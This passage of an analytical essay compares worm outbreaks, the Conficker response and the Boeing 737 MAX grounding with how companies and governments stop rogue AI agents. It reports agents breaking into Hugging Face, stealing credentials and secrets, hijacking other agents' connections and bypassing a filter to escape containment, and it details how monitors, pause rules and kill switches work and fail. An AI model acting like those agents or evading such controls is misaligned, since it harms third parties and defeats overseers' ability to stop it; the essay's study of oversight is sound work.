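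Some routes remained open even then, and a fast worm could use them. If a worm tried 100 addresses a second, filtering by the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18 percent of the machines, even if the providers reacted in less than a second.

If defenders block a share b of a worm's routes, and the open ones are spread evenly, its doubling time rises from d to roughly d/(1 − b). Blocking 90 percent of Slammer's routes from the start would have lengthened its doubling time from 8.5 to 85 seconds. Starting from one machine, it would still have infected half of its targets in about 23 minutes. Blocking 99 percent would have delayed that point to just under four hours. Partial participation gives defenders time for a second response, such as patching, but it doesn't end the outbreak. Reacting faster can't make up for networks that don't take part, because the worm keeps spreading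 through them after everyone else has reacted.

The simulations leave out mistakes by defenders, although the researchers mention elsewhere in the paper that a blacklist can cut off machines that aren't infected. That risk probably grows when defenders have less time to check. An internet provider that acts within two minutes will sometimes disconnect a paying customer whose machine isn't infected.

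### The Conficker Working Group

Defenders organised a broad cooperative effort against Conficker, a worm that appeared on November 21, 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the response. Each day, infected machines tried to reach 250 new internet domain names to collect instructions from the worm's author. Researchers worked out how the worm generated these names so they could register them before the author could use them.

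The technical work was quick, but organising it took much longer. Piscitello (2010) recounts in *Conficker Summary and Review* that a security company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 domain names a day with its own money. On January 28, 2009, it asked for help from ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names. Microsoft, the FBI, ICANN and the companies that run the main domain registries met in Atlanta on February 3, 74 days after the worm appeared. By the time they announced their partnership on February 12, they had registered every name the worm would use for the next ten days.

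Researchers noticed the Conficker worm almost immediately, so detection accounts for very little of the delay. No organisation was responsible for blocking a threat to everyone, and the response depended on people who already knew one another. It also needed funding. An earlier attempt to block another network of hijacked computers by registering domain names had failed after about two weeks, when the company registering them could no longer afford it. ICANN solved this problem for Conficker by waiving its fees, which it said nobody had asked it to do before.

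The worm's author responded four days after the announcement with a version that could receive updates without using the domain names. Another version, found in late February, would start choosing from 50,000 names a day on April 1, spread across 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com or a country's own code). The group had less than three weeks to bring in registries in more than 100 countries. Some refused to block names without a court order, but most cooperated, and the group blocked the names on April 1.

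The group had been less successful in March, when it mistakenly left two names unregistered. In all, the worm's author moved nearly a million machines to the late-February version, which could also pass updates directly between infected machines. A week after April 1, the author used this ability to install fake antivirus software, which blocking the names could not prevent. Piscitello judges that registering names does not scale, because a worm's author can lengthen the list far more easily than defenders can cover it.

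Members of the group considered it a success because the worm's author never regained control of the machines with the older versions. They deserve credit for this, though it's hard to know how much harm they prevented. The Rendon Group notes that the author didn't seem to have tried very hard, and may have been frightened off by the publicity. Governments played a surprisingly small part. The US government contributed little, and President Obama later criticised its response as disorganised.

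### What stayed infected

The group thought its biggest failure was not cleaning the infected machines. A year after the worm appeared, between 5 and 13 million computers still had one of the older versions. Estimates of the worm's size varied widely. F-Secure, which had a commercial interest in the threat because it sells antivirus software, put the peak at 15 million, which other researchers thought was too high.

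*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected with the Conficker worm six years after defenders took over its domain names. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but the researchers found no evidence that the leading efforts had made a difference. Countries' technological development and use of unlicensed software explained much more of the variation in infection rates.

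Blocking Conficker's instructions had made it less urgent to remove the weaknesses that had let the worm in. Some internet providers may have decided that a worm its author could no longer control wasn't worth the trouble, since helping a customer clean a computer costs money and the customer may not have noticed anything wrong. But the infected machines were still easy targets, and about 284,000 of them also carried GameOver Zeus, another piece of malware, according to The Register (2015).

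### What carries over to AI agents

Slammer's victims began filtering its traffic within an hour because the worm had jammed their networks. Hugging Face needed more than two days to stop OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and the quieter break-in at Australia's Medicare portal went unnoticed for weeks. These two incidents show that better tools don't guarantee a faster response to a quiet intruder, but they are too few to show how long intruders usually go unnoticed in 2026.

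The agents also moved more slowly than a worm. They took more than six hours to gain control of Hugging Face's clusters because they had to find each weakness as they went. Slammer used the same flaw everywhere, so installing one patch in advance was enough to defend against it.

A large AI model takes longer to copy than Slammer, whose code was 376 bytes long and fitted in a single packet. METR found no decisive barrier to agents copying themselves on a large scale, but the size of the files and the need for scarce hardware should at least slow them down. If a hypothetical model's weights filled 500 gigabytes and an agent could send them at one gigabit a second, each copy would take 67 minutes, so defenders who responded within an hour would face only the original.

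If every copy then made another at the same pace, and 2,000 suitable servers were within reach, the agents would occupy them all in a little over 12 hours. That is closer to Code Red's speed than to Slammer's, and the real spread would probably be slower, since the agents would have to rent or break into every server. But connections inside a data centre can be much faster, and at 100 gigabits a second the same copy would take 40 seconds. Scarce hardware gives people much less protection when an agent is already inside a data centre full of suitable machines.

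Some agents could spread without copying their models. Software such as OpenClaw is small and usually sends its requests to a model on another company's servers. It could spread about as easily as an ordinary worm, but every copy would depend on that company. If the company could recognise the requests, it could cut off all the copies at once, much as a content filter does. This wouldn't work against agents that switched to stolen accounts or to a model whose weights anyone can download.

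The most worrying difference between agents and these worms is that agents can switch methods. Moore and colleagues mention that if a worm kept changing its own code, defenders might need a separate filter for every infected machine. Content filtering would then work no better than blacklisting, and in their simulation of Code Red the time allowed for a response would fall from two hours to 20 minutes. Conficker's author released a version that could get updates without the blocked names only four days after the group's announcement. OpenAI's agents got around the company's repair of its package server in less than two days.

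Broad participation would matter at least as much against AI agents as against worms. Advanced processors are scarce, and a fairly small number of companies rent out most of them, so those companies' cooperation could cover much of the available hardware, just as the largest internet providers covered most routes. But an agent could look up which companies had not agreed to cooperate and go to them first, whereas Code Red and Slammer found unprotected networks by trying addresses at random.

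## Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. Each time, a faulty sensor caused an automatic system to push the nose down. The pilots could disable this system with switches, but Boeing had assumed they would react within seconds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that had certified the aircraft, could have grounded it. It concluded within nine days of the first crash that the design had to change, but let the aircraft fly for another 126 days.

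The main account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Much of the committee's report is based on documents from Boeing and the FAA, so this criticism casts more doubt on its judgements than on its dates and figures.

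### The four-second assumption

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. If a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. It activated only with the autopilot off and the wing flaps retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a steep angle. Two cutout switches disabled it completely. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single fault could set it off repeatedly.

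According to the House committee, FAA guidance indicated that pilots should recognise and react to a runaway stabilizer (one that moves without a command) within four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but has no power to regulate. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) gives no figure in seconds, but confirms that Boeing assumed pilots would take "immediate action", as FAA guidance allowed.

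Because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". That rating didn't require the design to include a backup, such as a second sensor.

Boeing had evidence that the assumption was too optimistic. In late 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents, but told the House committee it could find no record of having informed the FAA. The test shows that a skilled professional can take too long to respond, though one slow response can't establish how long pilots usually take. A safety assessment has to allow for slow responses as well as typical ones.

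A second warning came in June 2016, after Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. A test pilot had trouble countering repeated activations, and an engineer wrote that a pilot who kept countering MCAS could end up with the aircraft badly out of trim, unable to fly level without constant force on the controls. Boeing still treated repeated activations as no worse than a single one.

### What the simulator left out

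Boeing's testers made the simulator's stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause that movement. The NTSB found that in the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can overload people and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or in the wrong order. The House committee also cites a 2016 dissertation that concluded pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event.

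Three crews are known to have faced this fault, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The first was flying the Indonesian aircraft the day before it crashed. An extra pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. The captain reported several alerts afterwards but didn't mention the switches, so the next day's crew lacked the information that would have helped them most.

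MCAS pushed that crew's aircraft down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered it each time with the switches on the control wheel, though not fully at the end. This kept the aircraft flying for a while but could not stop MCAS from starting again.

In Ethiopia, the first nose-down movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to reverse it about three seconds after it ended. His response therefore came roughly 12 seconds after the movement started, three times the assumed limit, though he may have pulled back on the control column sooner. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. This stopped MCAS, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew could not easily correct that, and they had to keep pulling to hold the aircraft level. The flight data suggest that about half a minute before impact they had switched the electric controls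 back on, probably to raise the nose. MCAS then activated again.

Neither investigation reported whether Boeing's test pilots expected the fault. But a pilot sent into a simulator to assess a particular hazard probably knows that something is about to go wrong. A response time measured this way leaves out most of the detection time and much of the decision time, because the person doesn't have to notice the problem, believe it or rule out other explanations. It mainly measures how quickly someone can carry out a familiar action.

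The same goes for an AI company that announces a shutdown drill in advance. Its engineers might end a test run in two minutes because they already know which run to stop and know that nobody will blame them for it. OpenAI's staff took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping their agents after a real alert on July 19, 2026.

### From the first crash to the second

The table shows how long the FAA had to act before the second crash.

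| Date | Event | Days since first crash |
|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes in Indonesia, killing 189 | 0 |
| November 6–7 | Boeing, then the FAA, warn pilots without naming MCAS | 8–9 |
| November 10 | Boeing describes MCAS to airlines | 12 |
| December 3 | FAA staff estimate more than 15 future fatal crashes without a fix | 35 |
| February 8, 2019 | Draft FAA review finds no breach of its rules | 102 |
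| March 10 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing 157 | 132 |
| March 11 | China grounds the MAX; the FAA says it may keep flying | 133 |
| March 12 | The European Union grounds it | 134 |
| March 13 | The United States grounds it | 135 |

The FAA depended heavily on Boeing, the company with the most to lose from a grounding, to understand MCAS and its dangers. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the agency had handed final approval of the system back to Boeing late in certification, and FAA engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the first crash. The Columbian quotes a government watchdog's finding that key FAA staff had not adequately understood how and when MCAS activated.

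In December, Boeing acknowledged several gaps in its work in a presentation to the FAA, including that it had not repeated one of its failure analyses after making MCAS more powerful. Boeing concluded that none of these gaps broke the rules, and the FAA reached the same conclusion in its draft review. They may have been correct, but following the rules does not guarantee that an aircraft is safe to fly.

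The interim warning also made a grounding seem less necessary. It told pilots to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer and to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The FAA had deleted the only mention of MCAS from the draft warning. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency.

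This argument has some merit, because a crew in trouble needs instructions more than explanations. Mica Endsley, an expert on how people interact with machines and a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed. She told Congress that the warning listed many possible symptoms without helping pilots identify the cause, and that an MCAS fault looked quite different from an ordinary runaway stabilizer. The Ethiopian crew did find the right switches, perhaps with the warning's help, but their plane still crashed.

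A permanent fix always seemed close, even as its date slipped, and a grounding can look excessive when the remedy is only weeks away. On November 27, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that new software might take about six weeks, or until early January. Boeing later moved its target to April 12, and the FAA expected the fix by July.

Cost may have mattered too, although the House committee's account of these months does not show FAA officials considering it. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. By December 2019, after nine months of grounding, it had about 400 undelivered aircraft in storage and was about to suspend production. Waiting therefore exposed more passengers to the fault and made an eventual grounding more expensive.

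### The FAA's defence and its own estimate

Dickson defended the FAA at a hearing in December 2019, calling it "data-driven" and saying it had not known the root cause of the first crash. In written answers afterwards, he acknowledged that the FAA had known a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. He also wrote that when the FAA issued its warning in November 2018, it had already decided that the permanent fix would be a design change. Investigators took a year to explain the crash completely, but the FAA did not need a complete explanation to see that the same thing could happen again.

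FAA staff had predicted that if pilots received only the warning and Boeing never fixed MCAS, the 737 MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, or about one every two years, killing over 2,900 people. They expected the fleet to reach 4,800 aircraft.

The FAA expected a fix within months, which makes this estimate less damning. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. At that rate, a fleet of 387 would have had about a 2 percent chance of a fatal crash in the seven months from December to July. Officials could have considered that risk tolerable, though Dickson said that no number of accidents is acceptable.

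The estimate's weakest assumption was that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. By December, two crews were known to have faced the fault. One had crashed and the other had needed help from a third pilot. If only 1 percent of crews failed, the chance that at least one of two would fail was about 2 percent. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the FAA, which was studying MCAS only because a crash had happened and could hope that its warning would help later crews. But if one crew in ten failed, the same method would give more than 150 crashes over the fleet's life and about a one in five chance of a crash before July. Boeing's ten-second simulator result was a good reason to consider a failure rate that high, but the House committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the result.

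The estimate may not have reached the people who could have acted on it. FAA staff presented it to a review board in Seattle on December 11, but Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, later said he was not familiar with its details. The FAA would not tell the committee which other officials knew about it. In February 2019, Bahrami and his colleagues described the first crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off", which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 15 more crashes. OpenAI had a similar problem in June 2026, when its on-call staff found the agents' message board but its incident leaders didn't learn of it.

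### Three days in March

The FAA's request for more evidence was easier to defend after the second crash. The FAA received preliminary flight data on March 11, but that data was not detailed enough to compare with the data from Indonesia, according to Airlinerwatch (2023). Officials were also hearing that the aircraft's configuration might rule out MCAS as a cause. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that a review by the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, found that the FAA had waited for better data and not overruled its own staff.

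On the morning of March 13, Boeing used better data to show Bahrami that the two flights had followed similar paths, and that a part recovered from the wreckage indicated retracted flaps, the setting in which MCAS operates. Bahrami said he then told Dan Elwell, the acting head of the FAA, that they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA announced the grounding at 3 p.m. that day, within hours of getting the evidence it wanted.

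Other regulators had acted on less evidence. By March 12, Britain, France, Germany, Australia, Singapore and several other countries had joined China in suspending MAX flights. They did not yet know what had happened in Ethiopia, but they were alarmed that a new model had crashed twice in five months. If the crashes were unrelated, a brief grounding would have meant some cancelled flights, whereas waiting risked another crash.

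The American fleet's risk of a crash over three days was small. Between the two crashes, the worldwide fleet flew roughly 113 aircraft-years, with one crash at the end. US airlines had 74 of the aircraft, so at the same rate their chance of a crash in three days was about half a percent. A rate based on one crash is very uncertain, but the four months before the second crash were clearly much more dangerous than those three days.

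China's early decision probably put pressure on the others. The first regulator to ground an aircraft risks looking foolish if the alarm proves false, but each one that follows makes the next decision easier to defend. Eventually the regulators that still allow flights have to explain themselves, as Elwell did on the evening of March 12, when he said publicly that other authorities had given the FAA no data that would justify a grounding. US airlines operated less than a fifth of the fleet, so foreign governments could keep most of it on the ground without American agreement.

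The FAA reversed its decision the next day, citing new evidence, and the timing of Boeing's call supports that explanation. Foreign pressure may still have made everyone search for that evidence more urgently. Governments could influence one another in the same way over a dangerous AI model, if they had the legal power to stop it.

The FAA described the grounding as temporary, but it was still in force 18 months later. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) states that the agency, working with Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and review panels, identified seven safety issues that had played a role in the crashes. Anthropic's Fable 5 also took much longer to restore than to withdraw, but the danger in that case may have been exaggerated. The 737 MAX stayed grounded because it had real defects, some of which the FAA might have found earlier if it had grounded the aircraft after the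 first crash.

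## Stopping procedures inside AI companies

OpenAI published rules for its own staff in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Staff have half an hour to understand a serious alarm, and if they still aren't sure by then, they are expected to pause whatever set it off. This is a more realistic allowance for human reaction times than Boeing made when it assumed that pilots would react to a fault within seconds and designed with little margin for those who took longer.

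### The thirty-minute rule

The procedure starts with chain-of-thought monitors, which OpenAI described on August 18. Their first layer consists of detectors that inspect the model's internal activity every time it produces a token, a short piece of text. When a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to automated investigators that use more computing power. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

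OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something concerning. For the most serious alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

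The first half hour begins when the monitoring system detects the activity, not when the agent starts it, so a company can overlook an agent for a week without missing a deadline. After detection, the two limits together allow an hour before someone orders a pause.

Much of this was in force by the end of August. OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since August 7, it had also required monitoring for any use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's August 26 technical report lists other parts as unfinished. The company wanted to monitor every job that connects a model to tools. It was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people paged didn't answer, and on software to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of task, agent or workload.

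### The rule applied to July's attacks

The published times allow a rough estimate of what the rule could have done in July. The estimate assumes that the monitor raises the alarm at once, staff take the full 30 minutes, and they then pause every run that could read the agents' message board. The trigger for July 11 is the upload of a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC, and the trigger for July 19 is the alert that OpenAI actually received at 12:03.

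| Event | Time (UTC) | Time after the trigger | Would the pause have come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theft of internal data from Hugging Face | July 11, 04:38 | 3 min | No |
| Stolen credentials shared on the message board | July 11, 05:04 | 29 min | No |
| First command run on a Hugging Face machine | July 11, 16:07 | 11 h 32 min | Yes |
| Theft of a key to Hugging Face's private network | July 11, 20:18 | 15 h 43 min | Yes |
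| Administrator rights over several clusters | July 11, 22:43 | 18 h 8 min | Yes |
| Theft of 956 secrets from OpenAI | July 19, 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Yes |
| Full control of the machine running Artifactory | July 19, 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Yes |
| Takeover of other agents' connections | July 19, 17:00 | 4 h 57 min | Yes |

On July 11 the pause would have come at 05:05, one minute after an agent shared the stolen credentials. Hugging Face would have lost some data and had to replace those credentials, but the agents would have stopped 11 hours before they could run commands on its machines. On July 19 the pause would have come at 12:33 instead of 17:37. Allowing another 30 minutes for notification would not change any of the answers in the table.

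The assumption that staff would pause every relevant run is probably too generous. On July 11 they might have paused only the run that uploaded the file, leaving agents in other runs able to use the credentials on the board. On July 19 they might not have known by 12:33 which runs had caused the alert, so they might have had to cut off everything that used the shared server. OpenAI's planned tools for halting evaluations by type would have helped on both days.

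The result also depends on what triggers the alarm. An agent had prepared the malicious file by 03:12, 83 minutes before the upload. If a monitor had detected the plan then, a pause could have come by 04:12, even if staff used both half-hours in full, and the file would never have reached Hugging Face.

OpenAI's claim that its current monitors would have given more than a day's warning goes further still. If the breach means the first theft of data, staff would have had to pause the agents by about 05:08 on July 10, more than four hours before an agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials it shared with the others. But the claim is untested, and OpenAI's report doesn't explain how the company arrived at it. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring after it knew what these agents had done, so this attack should be unusually easy for the new monitors to catch.

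### The first real alarm

OpenAI had to use the procedure in a real escape on September 20, when an agent in a training run got around a filter and reached an outside chatbot. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Both steps were well within OpenAI's limits. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement, five times as long as the rule allows.

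The technical fault only partly explains this delay, because a person could have stopped the run much earlier. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run's failure to stop automatically led to confusion about whether it should stop at all. Staff seem to have taken the system's inaction as a sign that the alarm was not serious enough to stop the run. Under the August rule, their uncertainty was a reason to pause. An automatic stop that fails can therefore slow people down, because they expect it to stop the run for them.

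The delay probably did little harm, since the agent was only using the chatbot for help with a research question. OpenAI abandoned that training run and has since changed how it stops its models. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, an article in the Russian news outlet The Insider, describes a central system called Control Room that OpenAI had deployed by early November. Every research job has an identifier, and the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before it produces an answer. Control Room blocks the request if someone has stopped the job.

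OpenAI says that a model stops producing text within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company is trying to eliminate this delay, which occurs because the software stores each permission briefly instead of checking it every time. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system. A register of running models would have been useful in July, when the company took ten days to find every running copy of its research model.

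Control Room can stop a model but presumably not programs that its agents have started on other people's computers. On July 11, agents installed a program on Hugging Face's machines that fetched new commands every five seconds. Halting the models would have stopped the new commands, but the program would have kept running until someone at Hugging Face removed it.

### False alarms

A monitor can be right about nearly every harmless run and still produce mostly false alarms. If p is the share of runs that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous runs that the monitor flags, and f the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake, the chance that an alarm is real is:

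P(real) = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a company has 100,000 agent runs a day, ten of them dangerous (these numbers are invented). Its monitor flags eight of the dangerous runs and 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. That produces about 500 false alarms a day, so only 8 of about 508 alarms, or 1.6 percent, are real. If every alarm paged someone, a page would go out about every three minutes.

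This is why a second layer of automated investigators is useful. If they dismissed 95 percent of the false alarms and none of the real ones, staff would be paged 33 times a day, 8 of them for real alarms. If staff could then clear 20 of the 25 false alarms within half an hour, they would pause 13 runs a day, 5 of them unnecessarily.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic's monitoring missed about half of the malicious behaviour in the company's tests.

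The number of genuine but minor violations adds to responders' load. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. The incidents included failed attempts, and most had caused no harm outside the companies. Few would justify waking anyone. If a company sets the threshold for alerting on-call staff too low, the serious cases will be hard to pick out from the minor ones.

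OpenAI's rule requires anyone who wants a run to continue after an alarm to show that the alarm is false. An engineer who instead had to prove danger before stopping a run would usually let it continue, because only 8 of the 33 alarms in the invented example are real. At that rate, a pause is worthwhile on average if the harm it would prevent is a little more than four times the harm it does. Pausing one evaluation for an hour does little harm, so a serious alarm will nearly always meet that condition. The rule also protects the engineer, because colleagues can't easily call a pause a blunder when company policy required it.

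Responders could repeat the old mistake under the new rule, depending on how they interpret "false positive." A strict reading would have required OpenAI's responders to pause the run on June 27, because that alarm was accurate. But staff could still call such an alarm false on the grounds that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. The rule would be safer if staff could dismiss an alarm only after showing that the agent had stayed inside its test environment.

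### Who may stop a run

Half an hour is enough only if the people on call have the authority to act. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) distinguishes technical control, the ability to monitor or stop a system, from institutional control, which requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use that ability. OpenAI could have stopped the test on June 27, so the failure then was institutional. On September 20, the automatic stop failed, and the people on call then hesitated.

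Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to say publicly who can stop a system, and they set four conditions for the answer. It must name a person who owns the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, and include a number outsiders can measure. The company must also have used the stop or tested it under independent observation, or admit that it has done neither, in which case they regard the stop as only a claim.

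OpenAI's procedure partly meets these conditions. It has published dates and time limits, and staff have used it, although the result was poor. But the duty to pause falls on three teams, not on an identifiable person. In August, OpenAI was still deciding who held related powers, such as approving a restart.

The three teams may disagree, especially if the research team wants to finish its run. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to rocket launches, where each station reports in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch. If OpenAI adopted that principle, any one of the three teams could force a pause. This would fit the wording of the company's rule, since an alarm that one team still takes seriously isn't conclusively false.

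The paper also argues that the pay and promotion of the person who challenges a decision should not depend on the decision going ahead. Staff who say no need protection like that of workers on Toyota's assembly lines, who can pull a cord to stop the whole line and cannot be punished for it. OpenAI's default of pausing gives some of this protection, but only for the alarms it covers, so an employee with a vague worry and no alarm to cite would still need courage to object.

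Making one person answerable could lead to too many stops. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this danger to a surgeon refusing to operate on very sick patients to keep his death rate low. They want reviewers to judge the decision by the evidence and warnings available at the time, whatever the outcome. This is the right standard, but people find it hard to apply after a disaster. For urgent stops, a company could probably get most of the benefit by giving the power to whoever is on call and publishing that fact. The paper draws on fifty mechanisms from other fields, so it can't show how much faster a named person would stop an AI system.

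Anthropic appears to rely less on deadlines for its staff. Axios reports that its monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, stall a risky action and alert people, and that the company has focused more on whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown. One exception is the classifier Anthropic built after its models' break-ins, which ends a task automatically. David Rein's exercise for METR was a serious test of the company's monitors, but not of the people who would have to end a run.

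The general safety policies of leading developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, work on a slower timescale. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes conditions for halting development and deployment when a company's safeguards are inadequate, along with evaluations during training, before release and after release. These conditions can help executives decide whether to continue with a model. But they don't cover what an engineer who gets an alarm at night needs to know: whether she is allowed to end the run, how soon she must do it and whether anyone has tested the shutdown switch.

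### Stopping without a human decision

Even if staff had followed the thirty-minute rule exactly on July 11, they would have been too late to prevent the first theft. An automatic stop might have prevented it. If a monitor had raised the alarm at the time of the 04:35 upload and Control Room had taken its full 35 seconds, the agent would have stopped about two minutes before it took any data.

OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. The Insider reports that monitors watching OpenAI's most advanced models in training can already order Control Room to stop a job. The company has to decide beforehand what will trigger an automatic shutdown, as exchanges do with market circuit breakers.

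False alarms are less of an obstacle to automatic stops than they may seem, provided each stop affects only one run. In the invented example, stopping every run that the first monitor flagged would interrupt about half a percent of harmless runs. A company could tolerate that in routine testing, particularly if it could resume the runs later. It would be much less willing to let a monitor interrupt a training run that occupies thousands of processors, or every evaluation of a given type. Automatic stops are therefore easiest to justify when they interrupt little work, but agents that share credentials across runs may require a broader stop.

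One compromise is to pause the agent first and let a person decide afterwards. For the long-task model that it temporarily withdrew from internal use earlier in the year, OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user to examine what happened. The agent waits in the meantime, so a slow decision delays the work but doesn't give the agent more time to do damage.

If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, all requests to the models it covers fail until it is working again. In early November this applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days. This design is safer because an agent gains nothing by disabling the system. But a routine fault could halt much of OpenAI's research, and after a few such outages, staff might press for exceptions.

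Automatic stopping is less complete for OpenAI's customers. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its monitoring can block a conversation only if the request preserves the context in a form that lets the system recognise later parts of the same conversation. For some other requests, it can alert the developer but can't stop the conversation automatically. The monitoring doesn't cover requests made through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's developer interfaces, although other safety checks still apply there. OpenAI warns that the monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

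### Kill switches for sale

Companies that use agents can now buy a kill switch. In November 2026 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike launched one that stops an agent where it is running, keeps it from restarting and cuts off its access to the customer's network, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. Axios reports that MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, has a product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it.

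These products address a weakness, since many respondents to ISACA's poll didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system. Blocking an agent's credentials along with the agent takes care of part of the clean-up, which companies might otherwise leave until later. But a company that buys a switch still has to decide who may use it and test it to find out whether it works.

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of another cybersecurity company, Mitiga, told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did. He compared a kill switch to a brake, since a driver still has to know when to press it. Detection took up nearly all of OpenAI's response time in July, which supports his point.

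The objection is weaker for other incidents. On September 20 OpenAI knew within 20 minutes which run was misbehaving, but the agent kept going for another two and a half hours. Summer Yue knew which agent was deleting her email and still had to run to her computer to stop it. As monitors improve, delays like these will probably make up a larger share of the response time, so reliable switches will become more valuable.

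Responders who don't know which agent is at fault can stop more agents than they need to. OpenAI can shut down a whole category of tests and lose only some research time. A hospital or bank that did the same with the agents its staff rely on could harm patients or customers, so it has a much greater need to identify the agent at fault.

A company's kill switch also works only on agents running on systems the company controls. Hugging Face could shut OpenAI's agents out of its network, but only OpenAI could stop them from running.

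## Who outside the company can order a shutdown

In July 2026, Hugging Face had no authority to make OpenAI stop its agents. A government could have that authority, but at the start of December 2026 no American law had been written to let an official order a developer to stop a model that had escaped the developer's control. Officials in Europe and the United States have other powers they could use, most of them designed for problems that develop more slowly.

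### Powers already in force

The European Commission has the clearest standing power. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a company restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A company that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

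The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and it must normally allow at least ten working days for a response before acting, except in an emergency. Even an immediate withdrawal would have done little in July, because the power covers what companies offer in Europe. The research model behind most of the attack was never on the market, and recalling GPT-5.6 Sol would have cut off European customers without stopping OpenAI's internal tests.

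The US government has forced a company to switch off its models once, when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The order took effect within hours. Congressman Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, has cited that episode in arguing for a proper shutdown law, according to Infostart's *Vészféket kaphat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). Export controls are poorly suited to stopping a runaway agent, since a developer could comply by blocking foreigners' access to the agent while it kept running.

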